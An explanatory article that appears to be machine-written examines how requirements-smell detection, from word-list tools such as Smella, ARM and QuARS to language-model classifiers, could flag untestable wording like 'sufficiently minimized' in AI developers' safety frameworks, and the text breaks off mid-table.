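# Detecting Vague Commitments in AI Safety Frameworks with Requirements-Smell Methods

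## Safety frameworks and what makes a commitment testable

A safety framework is an AI developer's policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. For example, a model might help someone build a biological weapon, or might itself attack critical computer systems without human guidance. Developers write these policies mostly in ordinary prose, so an outsider who wants to know whether a company kept its commitments has to start from that prose.

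Some promises in safety frameworks are easy to check. Under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic had to test its models for dangerous abilities every three months. The policy's update page (Anthropic, 2026) still includes the company's October 2024 admission that it finished one round of testing three days late. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises not to deploy models above a certain level of ability "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". This wording sets no deadline or numerical limit that OpenAI could be shown to have missed.

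### Thresholds and safeguards

Most frameworks have an if-then structure. If a model reaches a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold, the framework calls for further safeguards. These are usually tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and limits on what users can get the model to do.

OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives a "novice" meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI then requires stronger security, and safeguards against misuse before outside release. At the Critical level it requires safeguards during development as well, and it promises to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

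OpenAI applied this structure in 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated August 18, disclosed preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. By then, OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned training run of that type on hold. It released the model on September 3 with strengthened protections, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model at the Critical level. An outsider can confirm the declared level and the release date, but not whether the protections had *sufficiently* minimized the risk by then, because the commitment includes no standard for checking OpenAI's judgement.

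### Origins and current versions

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. OpenAI followed with a beta version, dated December 18, 2023 in the *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* entry of AGORA, a database of AI governance documents. Google DeepMind's first version came out on May 17, 2024. Later that month, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more have since joined. METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025. All twelve cover safeguards on deployment, nine set capability thresholds, and eight give conditions for halting development.

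Safety frameworks change often, so any remark about their wording needs a version number. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its framework since 2023. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. Google DeepMind lists version 3.1, of April 17, 2026, as its latest. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) found no newer version in late September. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, includes an assessment against the "tracked capability levels" that Google introduced in 3.1.

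Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 15, 2025, and is the oldest of the three. It may be replaced soon, since Axios reported in August that OpenAI is rewriting it (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). No successor seems to have appeared yet, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, still uses version 2's categories. OpenAI also has a Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, which explains how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, but OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

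### Testability

Engineers who write specifications encountered untestable wording long before AI developers did. The international standard for requirements engineering, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, lists verifiability as a quality of a good requirement. The wording must allow someone to prove, to the customer's satisfaction, that the finished system meets the requirement, and measurable requirements make this easier. For example, "Pages shall load within two seconds on the reference connection" is verifiable, provided someone has defined the reference connection, while "Pages shall load quickly" is not.

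The criterion needs one change for safety frameworks, because a framework has no customer who can refuse to pay, as the buyer of a payroll system can. OpenAI, for example, writes the commitment, builds the safeguards and decides whether they are good enough. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership can approve or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision. An outsider therefore has to take the customer's place. A commitment is testable if an outsider with stated evidence could decide whether the developer kept it, and if two competent assessors would usually agree.

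"With stated evidence" matters. The dates of Anthropic's evaluations were internal information, yet the three-month promise was testable, since anyone given the dates could count the days. Whether a company releases the evidence is a separate problem from whether its wording would let the evidence decide anything. (Even this promise was less tidy than it looks. Anthropic later called its own definition of the interval ambiguous, rewrote it and lengthened the interval to six months.)

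Agreement between assessors is harder to get. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised not to rely on such assessments alone. For every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" the abilities of Claude Opus 4.5, it would write a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 that same month. An outsider can check whether a report exists, although the word "clearly" leaves room for dispute about which models require one. It is much harder to settle whether a report's conclusions are right. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a broader document published in August, is also easy to find, but one of the claims it defends, that expected harm from known misalignment "is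 low", is harder to check.

The test applies only to commitments, meaning sentences that state what the developer will do. Frameworks and the pages around them also contain goals, recommendations and descriptions. Google, for instance, recommends levels of security for models that cross its thresholds, and Anthropic labelled its 2024 outline of planned safeguards "non-binding". A goal can still be more testable than a commitment. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves a goal to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks (inputs that get past a model's safeguards) by January 1, 2027. The method was to be at least as good as the combined efforts of the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. Anthropic said in advance that it would judge success by a report comparing the two sets of findings, and in October 2026 it announced that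 it had met the goal. The goal was less binding than OpenAI's "sufficiently minimized" commitment, but Anthropic specified far more about what would count as success.

### Four things that people call vagueness

Complaints about "vague" promises run together several faults that need different repairs.

A word is vague in the strict sense if it has borderline cases and no fixed cut-off. Google's tracked capability levels are meant to catch "significant but not severe levels of harm", as Rijo quotes them. Significant harm is clearly less than severe harm, but the boundary between them is unclear. More information about a particular harm may not help to classify it, because the uncertainty is in what the words mean.

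A statement is ambiguous when it has more than one distinct reading. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic described a threshold at which AI would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The figures are hardly vague, but readers pointed out that the sentence could mean either that the abilities of AI systems were improving twice as fast or that researchers had become twice as productive. The second could happen without the first. Version 3.1 settled on the first reading.

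Google DeepMind's summary of its framework contains an example of generality. The company undertakes to "involve external parties" in its approach. The phrase has few borderline cases and only one natural reading, but it is so broad that a professor, a government institute and a paid auditor would all count. An outsider could check such a promise without much trouble, but the developer could also keep it with very little effort.

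The same sentence opens with "Where required or appropriate", which is discretionary because it lets someone choose whether the promise applies at all. A commitment can be discretionary even when its terms are exact. xAI's framework, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, outlines quantitative thresholds that the company "may utilize", so it is not bound to use them. Discretion doesn't always weaken a framework. Anthropic added a line in version 3.1 of its policy to clarify that it remains free to pause development whenever it deems this appropriate, even where the policy does not require a pause. This lets it be more careful than it promised without weakening its promises.

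A single sentence can be vague, ambiguous, too general and discretionary at once, and each problem has a different fix. The drafter can fix vagueness by setting a cut-off, ambiguity by choosing one reading, and generality by using a narrower noun. To fix discretion, the drafter has to say who decides and on what grounds, or remove the choice.

### What "significant", "sufficient" and "appropriate" leave out

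"Significant" works much like "tall". A tall seven-year-old is shorter than a short basketball player because "tall" compares a height with a standard that depends on the group the speaker has in mind, called the comparison class. In symbols, x is significant if m(x) ≥ s(C), where m(x) is the size of x and s(C) is the standard for comparison class C. Without C, "x is significant" has no definite content.

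Developers sometimes supply the comparison. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry refers to "meaningful" assistance relative to the tools available in 2021, and Google measures a model's contribution against a world without generative AI. This fixes C but leaves s(C) open. Suppose novices complete 20% of the steps in a laboratory procedure with the tools of 2021, and 30% with the model. Two assessors can accept both figures and still disagree about whether the assistance is meaningful, and the wording of the threshold can't resolve their disagreement.

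"Sufficient" means sufficient for some purpose, and the word can be exact when that purpose is definite. An amount is sufficient if it is at least the minimum needed to achieve the purpose. For example, ten metres of rope is sufficient to reach the ground from a window eight metres up, regardless of how long other ropes are.

The phrase "sufficiently minimized" doesn't specify what the reduction in risk must be sufficient for. Strictly, to minimize a risk is to reduce it as far as possible, but "sufficiently" weakens this to "reduce it far enough". The natural reading is "far enough for deployment to be acceptable". On that reading, OpenAI has promised to deploy a model only when the risk is low enough to deploy it, and it is hard to see how a company could break such a promise in its own judgment. The framework also has a section on the sufficiency of safeguards and an appendix of illustrative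 ones, and OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced "stronger requirements" for what the phrase means in practice. An assessor would have to work out from these sources what the reduction must be sufficient for.

Neither word has a unit, since each relates an amount to a standard without specifying either. OpenAI's text is more specific about "severe harm", which a footnote defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It's unclear whether 1,500 people would count as "thousands", but two assessors would agree about most cases. The footnote covers only the size of a risk and not its probability, so "sufficiently" is the only indication of how unlikely a disaster of that scale must become before OpenAI may deploy.

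One of OpenAI's tests for Critical self-improvement comes closer to being measurable. It requires a generational advance in models to take a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace kept up for "several months". "Several" is still vague, and people could disagree about what counts as a generation, but an assessor would at least know what to measure.

"Appropriate" is the loosest of the three. It means suited to the circumstances, and suitability has no single scale. A safeguard can be cheap, quick to install and strong against amateurs, but weak against a state attacker. Two assessors may agree on these facts and still weigh them differently. The word therefore tends to leave the judgment to whoever is deciding, even when the sentence doesn't say who that is.

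### The usual wording

Frameworks seldom call a model "sufficiently safe", but they use related expressions for the same purpose. The phrase appears in none of the passages on capability thresholds that METR's survey quotes from nine developers. The Anthropic wording below comes from version 2.2 of its framework, which Anthropic has since replaced.

| Developer | Wording | What an assessor would still need |
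|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "sufficiently minimized" | The purpose, and a level of risk |
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | "acceptable levels" | Acceptable to whom, and how much |
| Amazon | "appropriate safeguards" | The circumstances, and who judges |
| Microsoft | "meaningful uplift" | A cut-off for "meaningful" |
| G42 | "substantially enhanced safeguards" | The starting point, and the size of the step |
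| Magic | "strong mitigations" | The attacker they must withstand |

Software engineers use programs to search specifications for wording like this. The programs look for requirements smells, which are signs at specific places in a text, such as a single word, that a requirement may be defective. No published study appears to have run such a program on safety frameworks, so the evidence on whether it could find their untestable promises has to come from similar kinds of text and from examples worked by hand. The examples so far are mixed. A search for suspect words would correctly flag "sufficiently minimized", but it could easily miss Anthropic's wording about two years of progress in one, which looked precise but left readers unsure what Anthropic meant to measure.

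## How word-list detectors find vague requirements

Programmers use the word "smell" for a visible sign that code may be badly written, such as the same passage appearing in several places. The repetition may be harmless, but it shows a reviewer where to look. *Rapid Quality Assurance with Requirements Smells* (Femmer, Méndez Fernández and colleagues, 2016) applies the idea to written specifications and defines a requirements smell by four properties. It indicates that a text may cause trouble for people who later build or test something from it. It isn't necessarily a defect, so someone has to judge each case in context. It has a definite location, such as a word or phrase, so a general complaint like "this specification is incomplete" doesn't qualify. It can also be detected by a concrete technique, even if that technique is often wrong.

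Each instance of a smell is called a finding. The simplest programs that find smells are word-list detectors, which look words up in a dictionary of suspect terms and apply a few grammar rules.

### The nine smells

The requirements standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 lists kinds of wording that make a requirement hard to verify or open to several readings. Femmer and colleagues derived nine smells from the list and built a prototype, Smella, that detects eight of them. It leaves out the ninth, incomplete references, because the specifications they studied contained no references.

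| Smell | Example | How Smella detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | "simple and efficient maintainability" | Word list |
| Ambiguous adverbs and adjectives | Record a fault if the quality is "too low" | Word list |
| Loopholes | "As far as possible, inputs are checked for plausibility" | Word list |
| Open-ended, non-verifiable terms | Sensors that work with "sufficient measurement accuracy" | Word list |
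| Superlatives | A signal in the "highest" resolution that the customer desires | Inflection |
| Comparatives | A display with "more exact build infos" | Inflection |
| Negative statements | "The system must not sign off users due to timeouts" | Word list and part of speech |
| Vague pronouns | "services for applications, which must communicate" with other software | Part of speech |
| Incomplete references | A citation of an "Unknown white paper" with no location | Not implemented |

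The sensor requirement allows someone to activate a system only if all required sensors work with sufficient accuracy. A tester can measure each sensor's error but can't decide whether the sensor passes, because the requirement sets no limit. OpenAI's "sufficiently minimized" commitment has the same gap. An engineer could fix the sensor requirement by adding a tolerance of, say, half a degree. It is much less obvious what number would fix OpenAI's sentence, but a word-list detector treats both sentences the same way.

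The first four smells in the table, which we can call the vagueness smells, matter most for untestable promises. The name is slightly imprecise, since a loophole such as "as far as possible" also gives the developer discretion. The four also overlap. "Efficient" is subjective, unspecific and hard to verify, and Femmer and colleagues admit that they could not always tell which of the four a finding belonged to.

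### What Smella does

Smella first splits a document into items. It splits a Word file by section and a spreadsheet by row, but it treats a PDF as a single item. For a safety framework published as a PDF, a user would want to split the text into sentences first, so that each finding refers to one commitment.

It then annotates every word. A part-of-speech tagger labels each word as a noun, adjective, pronoun and so on, using statistical patterns from text that people have labelled. Further analysis identifies inflections, such as the comparative form "faster". A lemmatizer reduces each word to its dictionary form, or lemma, so that "is", "are" and "were" all become "be". Lemmatizing is more precise than cutting off endings, which would reduce both "use" and "useful" to "use", even though only "useful" is likely to cause a dispute.

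The third step is the search itself. Smella compares lemmas with its word lists, and uses the grammatical labels for comparatives, superlatives and pronouns. For pronouns, it flags those that stand in for a noun, as "these" does in "the father of these", but not in "the father of these kids". In simplified form:

```
for each item in the document:
    label each word with part of speech, lemma and inflection
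    for each word or phrase in the item:
        if its lemma is on a smell's word list:
            report that smell and the location
        if it is a comparative or superlative:
            report that smell and the location
        if it is a pronoun standing in for a noun:
            report a vague pronoun and the location
show all findings to a reviewer
```

(Negative statements need both a word list and a part-of-speech label, which the sketch leaves out.)

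Finally, Smella marks the findings in the text much as a spell checker would, with an explanation and a possible improvement for each. The reviewer accepts or rejects each finding, and rejected findings disappear. The reviewer can also hide a whole category of smell.

The program never works out what a requirement means. It would flag "sufficient" in "sufficient accuracy, meaning an error below half a degree", and a person would have to notice that the rest of the phrase makes the word precise. The choice of list entries also matters, because English lemmatizers generally keep "sufficiently" separate from "sufficient". A list containing only the adjective would miss "sufficiently minimized".

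### ARM, QuARS and SREE

Smella is one of many tools for detecting requirements smells. *Characterizing Requirements Smells* (2024) cites a count of 41. Three earlier tools took noticeably different approaches to what to report.

NASA's *The Automated Requirement Measurement (ARM) Tool* describes a program that the agency developed in the 1990s to scan specifications for key words and phrases and summarize the results for project managers. ARM has a list of options ("can", "may", "optionally") and a list of twelve weak phrases, including "adequate", "timely" and "as appropriate". It also counts commands such as "shall" and measures the structure of the document. Wilson's *Writing Effective Requirements Specifications* reports that NASA used ARM on more than 50 specifications to direct human reviewers to particular weaknesses. NASA had stopped work on the tool by 2011, and Carlson and Laplante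 later reconstructed it in *The NASA automated requirements measurement tool* (2014).

These counts can help a manager compare two documents, or two versions of one document. They are less useful for checking a particular promise, because a count of thirty weak phrases doesn't show whether any important requirement is untestable. Short lists of fixed phrases also easily miss close variants. A list with "as appropriate" but not "appropriate" would miss Amazon's "appropriate safeguards".

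QuARS, short for Quality Analyzer for Requirement Specifications, is closer to Smella. *Using NLP tools to detect ambiguities in system requirements* (Bajceta, Leon and colleagues, 2022) describes its two kinds of analysis. One matches words against lists for vagueness ("significant", "adequate"), subjectivity ("take into account"), optionality ("possibly") and weakness ("could", "may"). The other examines sentence structure, for example to find sentences with several main verbs or subjects. QuARS also has a category for underspecified words, such as "testing" where the writer should have specified unit or functional testing. Google DeepMind's promise to involve "external parties" has the same fault, but QuARS could flag it only if its list of underspecified words included "parties".

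In *Avoiding Ambiguity in Requirements Specifications*, Tjong (2008) designed SREE for 100% recall, which means finding every instance of the problems within its scope. SREE looks up words in a list instead of using taggers or parsers, whose mistakes can hide a suspect word without anyone noticing. The user then decides which findings are real. The list draws on a study of industrial specifications and includes very common words such as "all", "any", "and", "or", "if", "only" and "they". Tjong uses "ambiguity" to cover vagueness and several related faults, because each of them can leave a reader unsure what a requirement means.

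Femmer and colleagues report that SREE's precision, the share of its findings that are correct, was 66–68% across two specifications. Tjong developed SREE's rules using both specifications, so the tool could well perform worse on unfamiliar text. Safety frameworks also consist largely of if-then commitments, so a detector that flags every "if" would mark many sentences without doing much to identify the vague ones.

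### How accurate Smella was

For *Rapid Quality Assurance with Requirements Smells*, Femmer and colleagues ran Smella on specifications from the carmaker Daimler, the chemicals company Wacker and the web developer TechDivision, and on 51 specifications by student teams at the University of Stuttgart. Smella produced 11,608 findings in 266,432 words, about 44 per 1,000. The students wrote about 86% of that text. Daimler's specifications had only 26 findings per 1,000 words, perhaps because their authors had recently been trained to write requirements.

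To estimate precision, pairs of researchers checked 616 findings against the definitions of the smells.

| Smell | Findings per 1,000 words | Correct / checked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | 1.8 | 66 / 69 | 0.96 |
| Ambiguous adverbs and adjectives | 0.3 | 17 / 21 | 0.81 |
| Loopholes | 4.1 | 43 / 60 | 0.72 |
| Open-ended, non-verifiable terms | 1.0 | 16 / 23 | 0.70 |
| Superlatives | 1.1 | 19 / 39 | 0.49 |
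| Comparatives | 3.9 | 42 / 88 | 0.48 |
| Negative statements | 6.2 | 42 / 129 | 0.33 |
| Vague pronouns | 25.3 | 48 / 187 | 0.26 |

The paper's 59% figure is the average of the eight smells' precisions, so the rare ambiguous adverbs count as much as the very common pronouns. Pooling the findings gives 293 correct out of 616, or 48%. Even this overstates the precision a user would see in ordinary use, because the researchers capped how many findings of each smell they checked. Pronouns made up 30% of their sample but 58% of everything Smella flagged. Weighting each smell's precision by how often the smell occurred gives about 38%.

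The four vagueness smells did much better, with 142 of 173 findings correct (82%). Weighting the smells by frequency lowers this only to 78%. Someone looking for untestable promises could therefore switch off the other smells and avoid most of the false alarms.

Many of those false alarms came from conditional clauses. Smella flags comparatives because phrases like "faster than the old system" leave the required speed unclear, but it also flags "if the system takes more than 1 second to respond", which is exact. It flags negatives in exact conditions too, such as "if the user input is not zero". Safety frameworks have an if-then structure, so they would probably produce more of these errors. Other false alarms came from simpler mistakes, such as when the program misclassified "provider" as a comparative adjective.

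To measure recall, the researchers read one document from each of the four sources, about 16,000 words in all, and found 200 real instances of the smells. Smella had detected 174 of them, or 87%. The average over categories is lower, at 82%, because of a low score on superlatives, which had only four instances. The researchers grouped the vagueness smells together because they were hard to tell apart, and Smella detected 64 of those 74 instances, or 86%.

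In calculating these recall figures, the researchers didn't count a vague word as missed if it wasn't in Smella's dictionary, because a user can always extend the dictionary. That is reasonable for testing whether the method works, but it means that the 86% measures how reliably Smella recognizes words it already has. It doesn't measure how much of the vague vocabulary in a new kind of document the dictionary would cover, and a dictionary built for engine control may well have no entry for "meaningful uplift".

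The researchers themselves sometimes disagreed about which findings were false alarms. When they independently rechecked a sample, their agreement was 0.53 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After discussing what should count as a false alarm, they rechecked different findings and reached 0.72.

### From a correct finding to a real defect

In this evaluation, a finding was correct if the flagged words were an instance of the smell, even if they caused no problems. For example, "quickly" is subjective language even if the developers already know what speed the customer wants.

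Femmer and colleagues tested the second question on a small scale by showing two experienced practitioners at TechDivision 20 findings, chosen from those already judged correct. The practitioners considered 13 of the 20 (65%) relevant and would have acted on ten, eight of them immediately. They had not previously noticed nine of the 20 problems.

The practitioners wanted to fix a request to map all fields between two systems "as far as possible", and one for "meaningfully" structured categories. They left alone a vague request to implement a news section with as little effort as possible, because the wording conveyed that the customer didn't want to pay much. They also saw little risk in "should", the most common source of loophole findings, because their developers treated it as an order and the company's requirements had never mattered in a legal dispute. The second reason wouldn't hold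 everywhere, and readers of a contract commonly take "should" to mean that a requirement is optional.

Smells also mattered less in some parts of a requirement than in others. TechDivision writes its requirements as user stories, in the form "As a visitor, I want this feature, so that I get this benefit". The benefit part had 64 findings per 1,000 words, against 35 for the feature part. The practitioners mostly didn't care about smells in the benefit part, because nobody builds or tests from it. Safety frameworks have similar material in their introductions and statements of purpose, so a framework could have a high overall count even if its commitments were fairly clear.

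Krisch and Houdek (2015), in *The myth of bad passive voice and weak words*, showed practitioners in the car industry findings for "weak words", meaning words that suggest imprecision. Femmer and colleagues report that the average precision was 12%, compared with 82% for Smella. The word lists and the tests differed, which helps explain the gap. A practitioner who knows the system can often supply what a sentence leaves out, and so may not consider a flagged word a problem.

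Krisch's later dissertation, *Sprachliche Kontrolle von Anforderungsdokumenten* ("Linguistic Control of Requirements Documents", 2017), examined 541 uses of thirteen German weak words, such as *lang* (long) and *hoch* (high), in Daimler specifications. Only 157 left real room for interpretation, so a plain word list would have wrongly flagged the other 71%. In many of the harmless uses, the surrounding sentence gave a measurement. "The signal must be sent for a long time" is untestable, but "for 5 seconds" is testable, and a plain list flags both because the German for the second is *5 Sekunden lang*.

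Krisch then wrote rules to recognize harmless contexts, such as a number and unit directly before the word. With the rules, the program gave 178 warnings, of which 28 were wrong, and missed seven real problems. On documents not used to write the rules, 58 of 227 warnings were wrong, or 26%, compared with 70% for a plain list. So a detector can eliminate many false alarms without understanding the text, at least where the missing information is usually a number in a predictable place. The approach didn't work for pronouns. Of 19,598 pronouns that could grammatically refer to more than one noun, only 258 were ambiguous to a reader who knew the subject, and Krisch concluded that a check for them wasn't worth running. Telling harmless ambiguity from harmful takes knowledge of the world, which is one reason researchers have turned to language models.

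Bajceta and colleagues ran four tools on 180 English requirements for a train propulsion system from the manufacturer Alstom. They compared the tools' output with the judgment of one Alstom engineer, who marked 74 of the requirements as ambiguous.

| Tool | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| ARM | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| QuARS | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| RETA | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| RCM | 0.68 | 0.38 |

RETA's 98% recall is less impressive given that it flagged nearly all of the 180 requirements, partly because it counts plurals and passive verbs as warning signs. Flagging every requirement would have given perfect recall and 41% precision, because 41% of the requirements were ambiguous. QuARS flagged 148 requirements, and its precision was only slightly higher than 41%.

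RCM, which Alstom developed for its own projects, was the only tool that clearly beat that baseline. The researchers used just four of its measures: optional wording, subjective wording, weak phrases and vague phrases such as "adequate" and "appropriate". This fits Smella's results, where vague words were also a better guide than pronouns and other grammatical features. But RCM's lists missed 46 of the 74 requirements that the engineer considered ambiguous. One engineer's opinion is also a weak standard, and RCM may have had an advantage because the requirements came from Alstom.

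Some detectors have much better reported results. *Characterizing Requirements Smells* mentions Paska, which achieved 89% precision and recall on 13 specifications from the financial sector. Paska builds on Rimay, a restricted form of English for writing requirements. Femmer and colleagues note that tools for such restricted languages can be very accurate but need requirements to have a specific structure, which safety frameworks don't have.

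Smell detection also misses much of what human reviewers notice. Femmer and colleagues compared Smella's findings with 381 defects that students had recorded in ten reviews of each other's specifications. The smells indicated hard-to-understand sentences, wording that left it unclear whether a requirement was binding, and unmeasurable quality requirements. They did not indicate the other kinds of defect, such as missing domain information.

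### How much recall is enough?

Some researchers think a detector with imperfect recall is hardly worth having. Kiyavitskaya, Zeni and colleagues, in *Requirements for Tools for Ambiguity Identification and Measurement in Natural Language Requirements*, hold that such tools should have 100% recall. Berry, Gacitua and colleagues (2012) similarly argued in a talk that for some tasks a user may be better off working entirely by hand than with a tool that misses anything. If a detector finds 86% of the vague words, someone who needs all of them still has to read the whole document. Worse, people who trust the detector may stop looking themselves and miss the other 14%.

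Femmer and colleagues reply that people use spell checkers every day, although these are far from perfect. The practitioners they interviewed welcomed Smella despite its misses. Femmer and colleagues also argue that low precision is tolerable when false alarms are quick to dismiss, and in their experience checking a finding often took only a few seconds.

Both positions seem right for different users. A drafter revising a framework benefits from every real problem a detector catches, and loses little if it misses some. An outsider who wants to declare a framework free of untestable promises needs near-perfect recall, which a word list can't provide. Even SREE's goal of 100% recall covered only the words on its list, so it wouldn't have helped with the double meaning in Anthropic's threshold about two years of AI progress. Since most frameworks are short enough to read in full, it makes sense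 for an assessor to read the whole text and use the detector as a second check.

### A projection for 10,000 words

If a 10,000-word policy had smells at the same rate as the specifications in the Smella study, the program would report about 440 findings. About 250 of them would be pronouns, and about 70 would be from the four vagueness smells.

If Smella's precision also carried over, about 55 of those 70 would be real instances of vague or discretionary wording. At 86% recall, the program would miss about nine more, plus any that use words not on its lists. The number worth fixing is much less certain. The TechDivision practitioners would have acted on half of the correct findings they saw, which suggests about 27. At the 12% precision that Krisch and Houdek found, only eight or nine of the original 70 would be worth fixing.

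The starting figure of 70 findings is also uncertain. At the rate in Daimler's specifications, the vagueness smells would produce about 40. Either way, an assessor could review every vagueness finding in an afternoon, but would have to discard anywhere from a few to most of them.

### German specifications and English policies

Most of this evidence comes from German specifications, and there are several reasons to expect different results from policy prose in English.

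Some of the differences favour English. German words change their endings more, and lemmatization errors were one reason Smella missed findings, so Femmer and colleagues suggest that a similar detector might do better in English. English also lacks the construction in which *lang* follows an exact duration, so one common source of false alarms in Krisch's study would largely disappear.

German has three grammatical genders, and a pronoun's gender often shows which noun it refers to. The English "it" lacks this clue, so more of the pronoun findings might be ambiguous in English, although common sense would still resolve most of them.

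Krisch tried the same methods on English specifications from Daimler and found that the rules needed rewriting, even within one company and one kind of document. The proportion of vague uses also differed. In one set of documents, 76 of 119 uses of "large" left room for interpretation, as did 594 of 620 uses of "should". A plain word list would have flagged "should" correctly 96% of the time, but these documents were instructions to suppliers, who need to know whether a feature is compulsory. In a policy, "should" may introduce a recommendation that the developer never meant as a commitment.

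The rules also differ on the kind of wording that matters most for safety frameworks. Krisch's German rules flag *ausreichend groß* ("sufficiently large"), while the English rules classify "large enough" as harmless. One of the supposedly harmless English requirements was that the time distance to an object be large enough for "comfortable driver interaction". This specifies the purpose of the distance, but two testers could easily disagree about what is comfortable.

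Safety frameworks also have different readers. Krisch points out that experts write specifications for other experts, and counts a gap as harmless if their shared knowledge fills it. An outsider reading a safety framework has much less of that knowledge and usually can't ask the author what a word means. Gaps that were harmless at Daimler could be serious in a framework, so the share of findings that matter there may be higher than 12%. However, Krisch's context rules worked largely because engineers often write a measurement next to a vague adjective. Policy writers seldom do, so such rules would rarely apply to frameworks.

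## Judging vague words in context with language models

Word lists for vague requirements commonly include "appropriate", although the word is often harmless. Under one Mercedes-Benz requirement, a car's entertainment system must send an alarm to the "appropriate" audio output of the selected occupants. The company's testers saw no defect, because the rest of the sentence identifies the output. They did object to a requirement that mandates automatic emergency calls on "certain" crash levels without listing those levels. Both examples come from *Context-Adaptive Requirements Defect Prediction through Human-LLM Collaboration* (Unterbusch and Vogelsang, 2026), which tests whether a language model can tell such cases apart.

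A plain word list flags both sentences. Krisch's context rules removed many false alarms by looking for a measurement beside the vague word, but neither sentence contains one. To avoid flagging the first sentence, a detector has to connect "appropriate" with "the selected occupants", and that depends on what the words mean.

### Harmful and harmless ambiguity

Chantree and colleagues introduced the terms "nocuous" and "innocuous" ambiguity in *Identifying Nocuous Ambiguities in Natural Language Requirements* (2006). An ambiguity is nocuous, or harmful, if readers are likely to interpret it differently and so build different things. It is innocuous if nearly everyone reads it the same way, even though the grammar allows another reading.

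Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, apply the distinction between innocuous and nocuous cases to requirements smells in general. One of their specifications, for the game Snake, contains the rule that the snake "must not collide" with the side of the board, or the game is over. The negative wording is a smell, but they class it as innocuous because nobody would misread it. They class a requirement that blocks be "sufficiently large" to view on a phone screen as nocuous.

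Chantree's group, and later Hui Yang and colleagues in work on pronouns, made harm measurable by asking a panel of people how they read each sentence. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the shares of the panel that choose each reading, and let τ be an agreement threshold. The ambiguity is nocuous if

max(p₁, p₂, …) < τ

Suppose eight of ten readers think "within the next 30 seconds" starts when an alarm sounds, and two think it starts when the test begins. The phrase is innocuous if the agreement threshold τ is 0.7 and nocuous if τ is 0.9. The right threshold depends on how much harm a misunderstanding would do, so a team designing brakes should set it higher than a team designing a video game.

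This works for ambiguity because the panel can choose from a list of readings. A vague phrase has no such list, but the panel can judge a case instead. For example, ten assessors could read the same evidence about a model and each decide whether its developer had "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a share p of all assessors would say yes, the chance that two of them agree is p² + (1 − p)². If p is 0.8, they agree only 68% of the time. For them to agree nine times in ten, about 95% of assessors must give the same answer, so requiring two assessors to "usually agree" is quite demanding.

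The panel needs hard cases, because even a vague word clearly applies, or clearly doesn't, in some cases. Ten assessors would presumably all say that a developer who released a dangerous model with no safeguards had broken the commitment, but their agreement wouldn't show how much is "sufficient". The choice of panel also matters, because people who work together may agree on a reading that outsiders would never guess, or may all misread the author in the same way.

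### How a language-model detector works

Convening a panel for every suspect phrase is expensive. A language-model detector tries to predict the result. The user gives a model the passage, definitions of the defects to look for, and usually some examples that people have already labelled. The model returns a label, the words responsible and a reason. For OpenAI's commitment, a good exchange might look like this:

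| Part | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Definition | Vague: has borderline cases and no fixed cut-off |
| Passage | The promise not to deploy until risks are "sufficiently minimized" |
| Labelled examples | "Certain crash levels": defect. "Appropriate audio output of the selected occupants": harmless |
| Surrounding text | The framework's section on the sufficiency of safeguards, and its footnote on severe harm |
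| Label returned | Vague |
| Location returned | "sufficiently minimized" |
| Reason returned | The text defines the size of the harm but gives no acceptable probability |

A prompt can include a few labelled examples (few-shot prompting) or none (zero-shot prompting). In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes its reasoning before the label, so that the reasoning can influence the label. A developer can also fine-tune a model by training it further on labelled examples, which usually takes many more examples than few-shot prompting.

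A detector can wrongly flag a term as vague if it doesn't see the text that clarifies it. *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities* (2026) describes a detector that searches project documents for passages that might settle a term's meaning. The detector raised false alarms when a requirement referred to an outside document missing from the collection. Safety frameworks would cause the same problem. A detector given only the sentence containing "severe harm" could reasonably flag "severe", although OpenAI's footnote gives figures for it.

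### Adapting to one company's judgments

Unterbusch and Vogelsang used 1,266 Mercedes-Benz requirements, each with a word from the company's own list of weak words. Company testers had labelled half of them defective and half harmless. GPT-4.1 mini had to predict the testers' label for each word in its sentence. When labelled examples were available, it received the six defective and six harmless ones most similar to the requirement.

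| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Flag every requirement | 0.50 | 1.00 |
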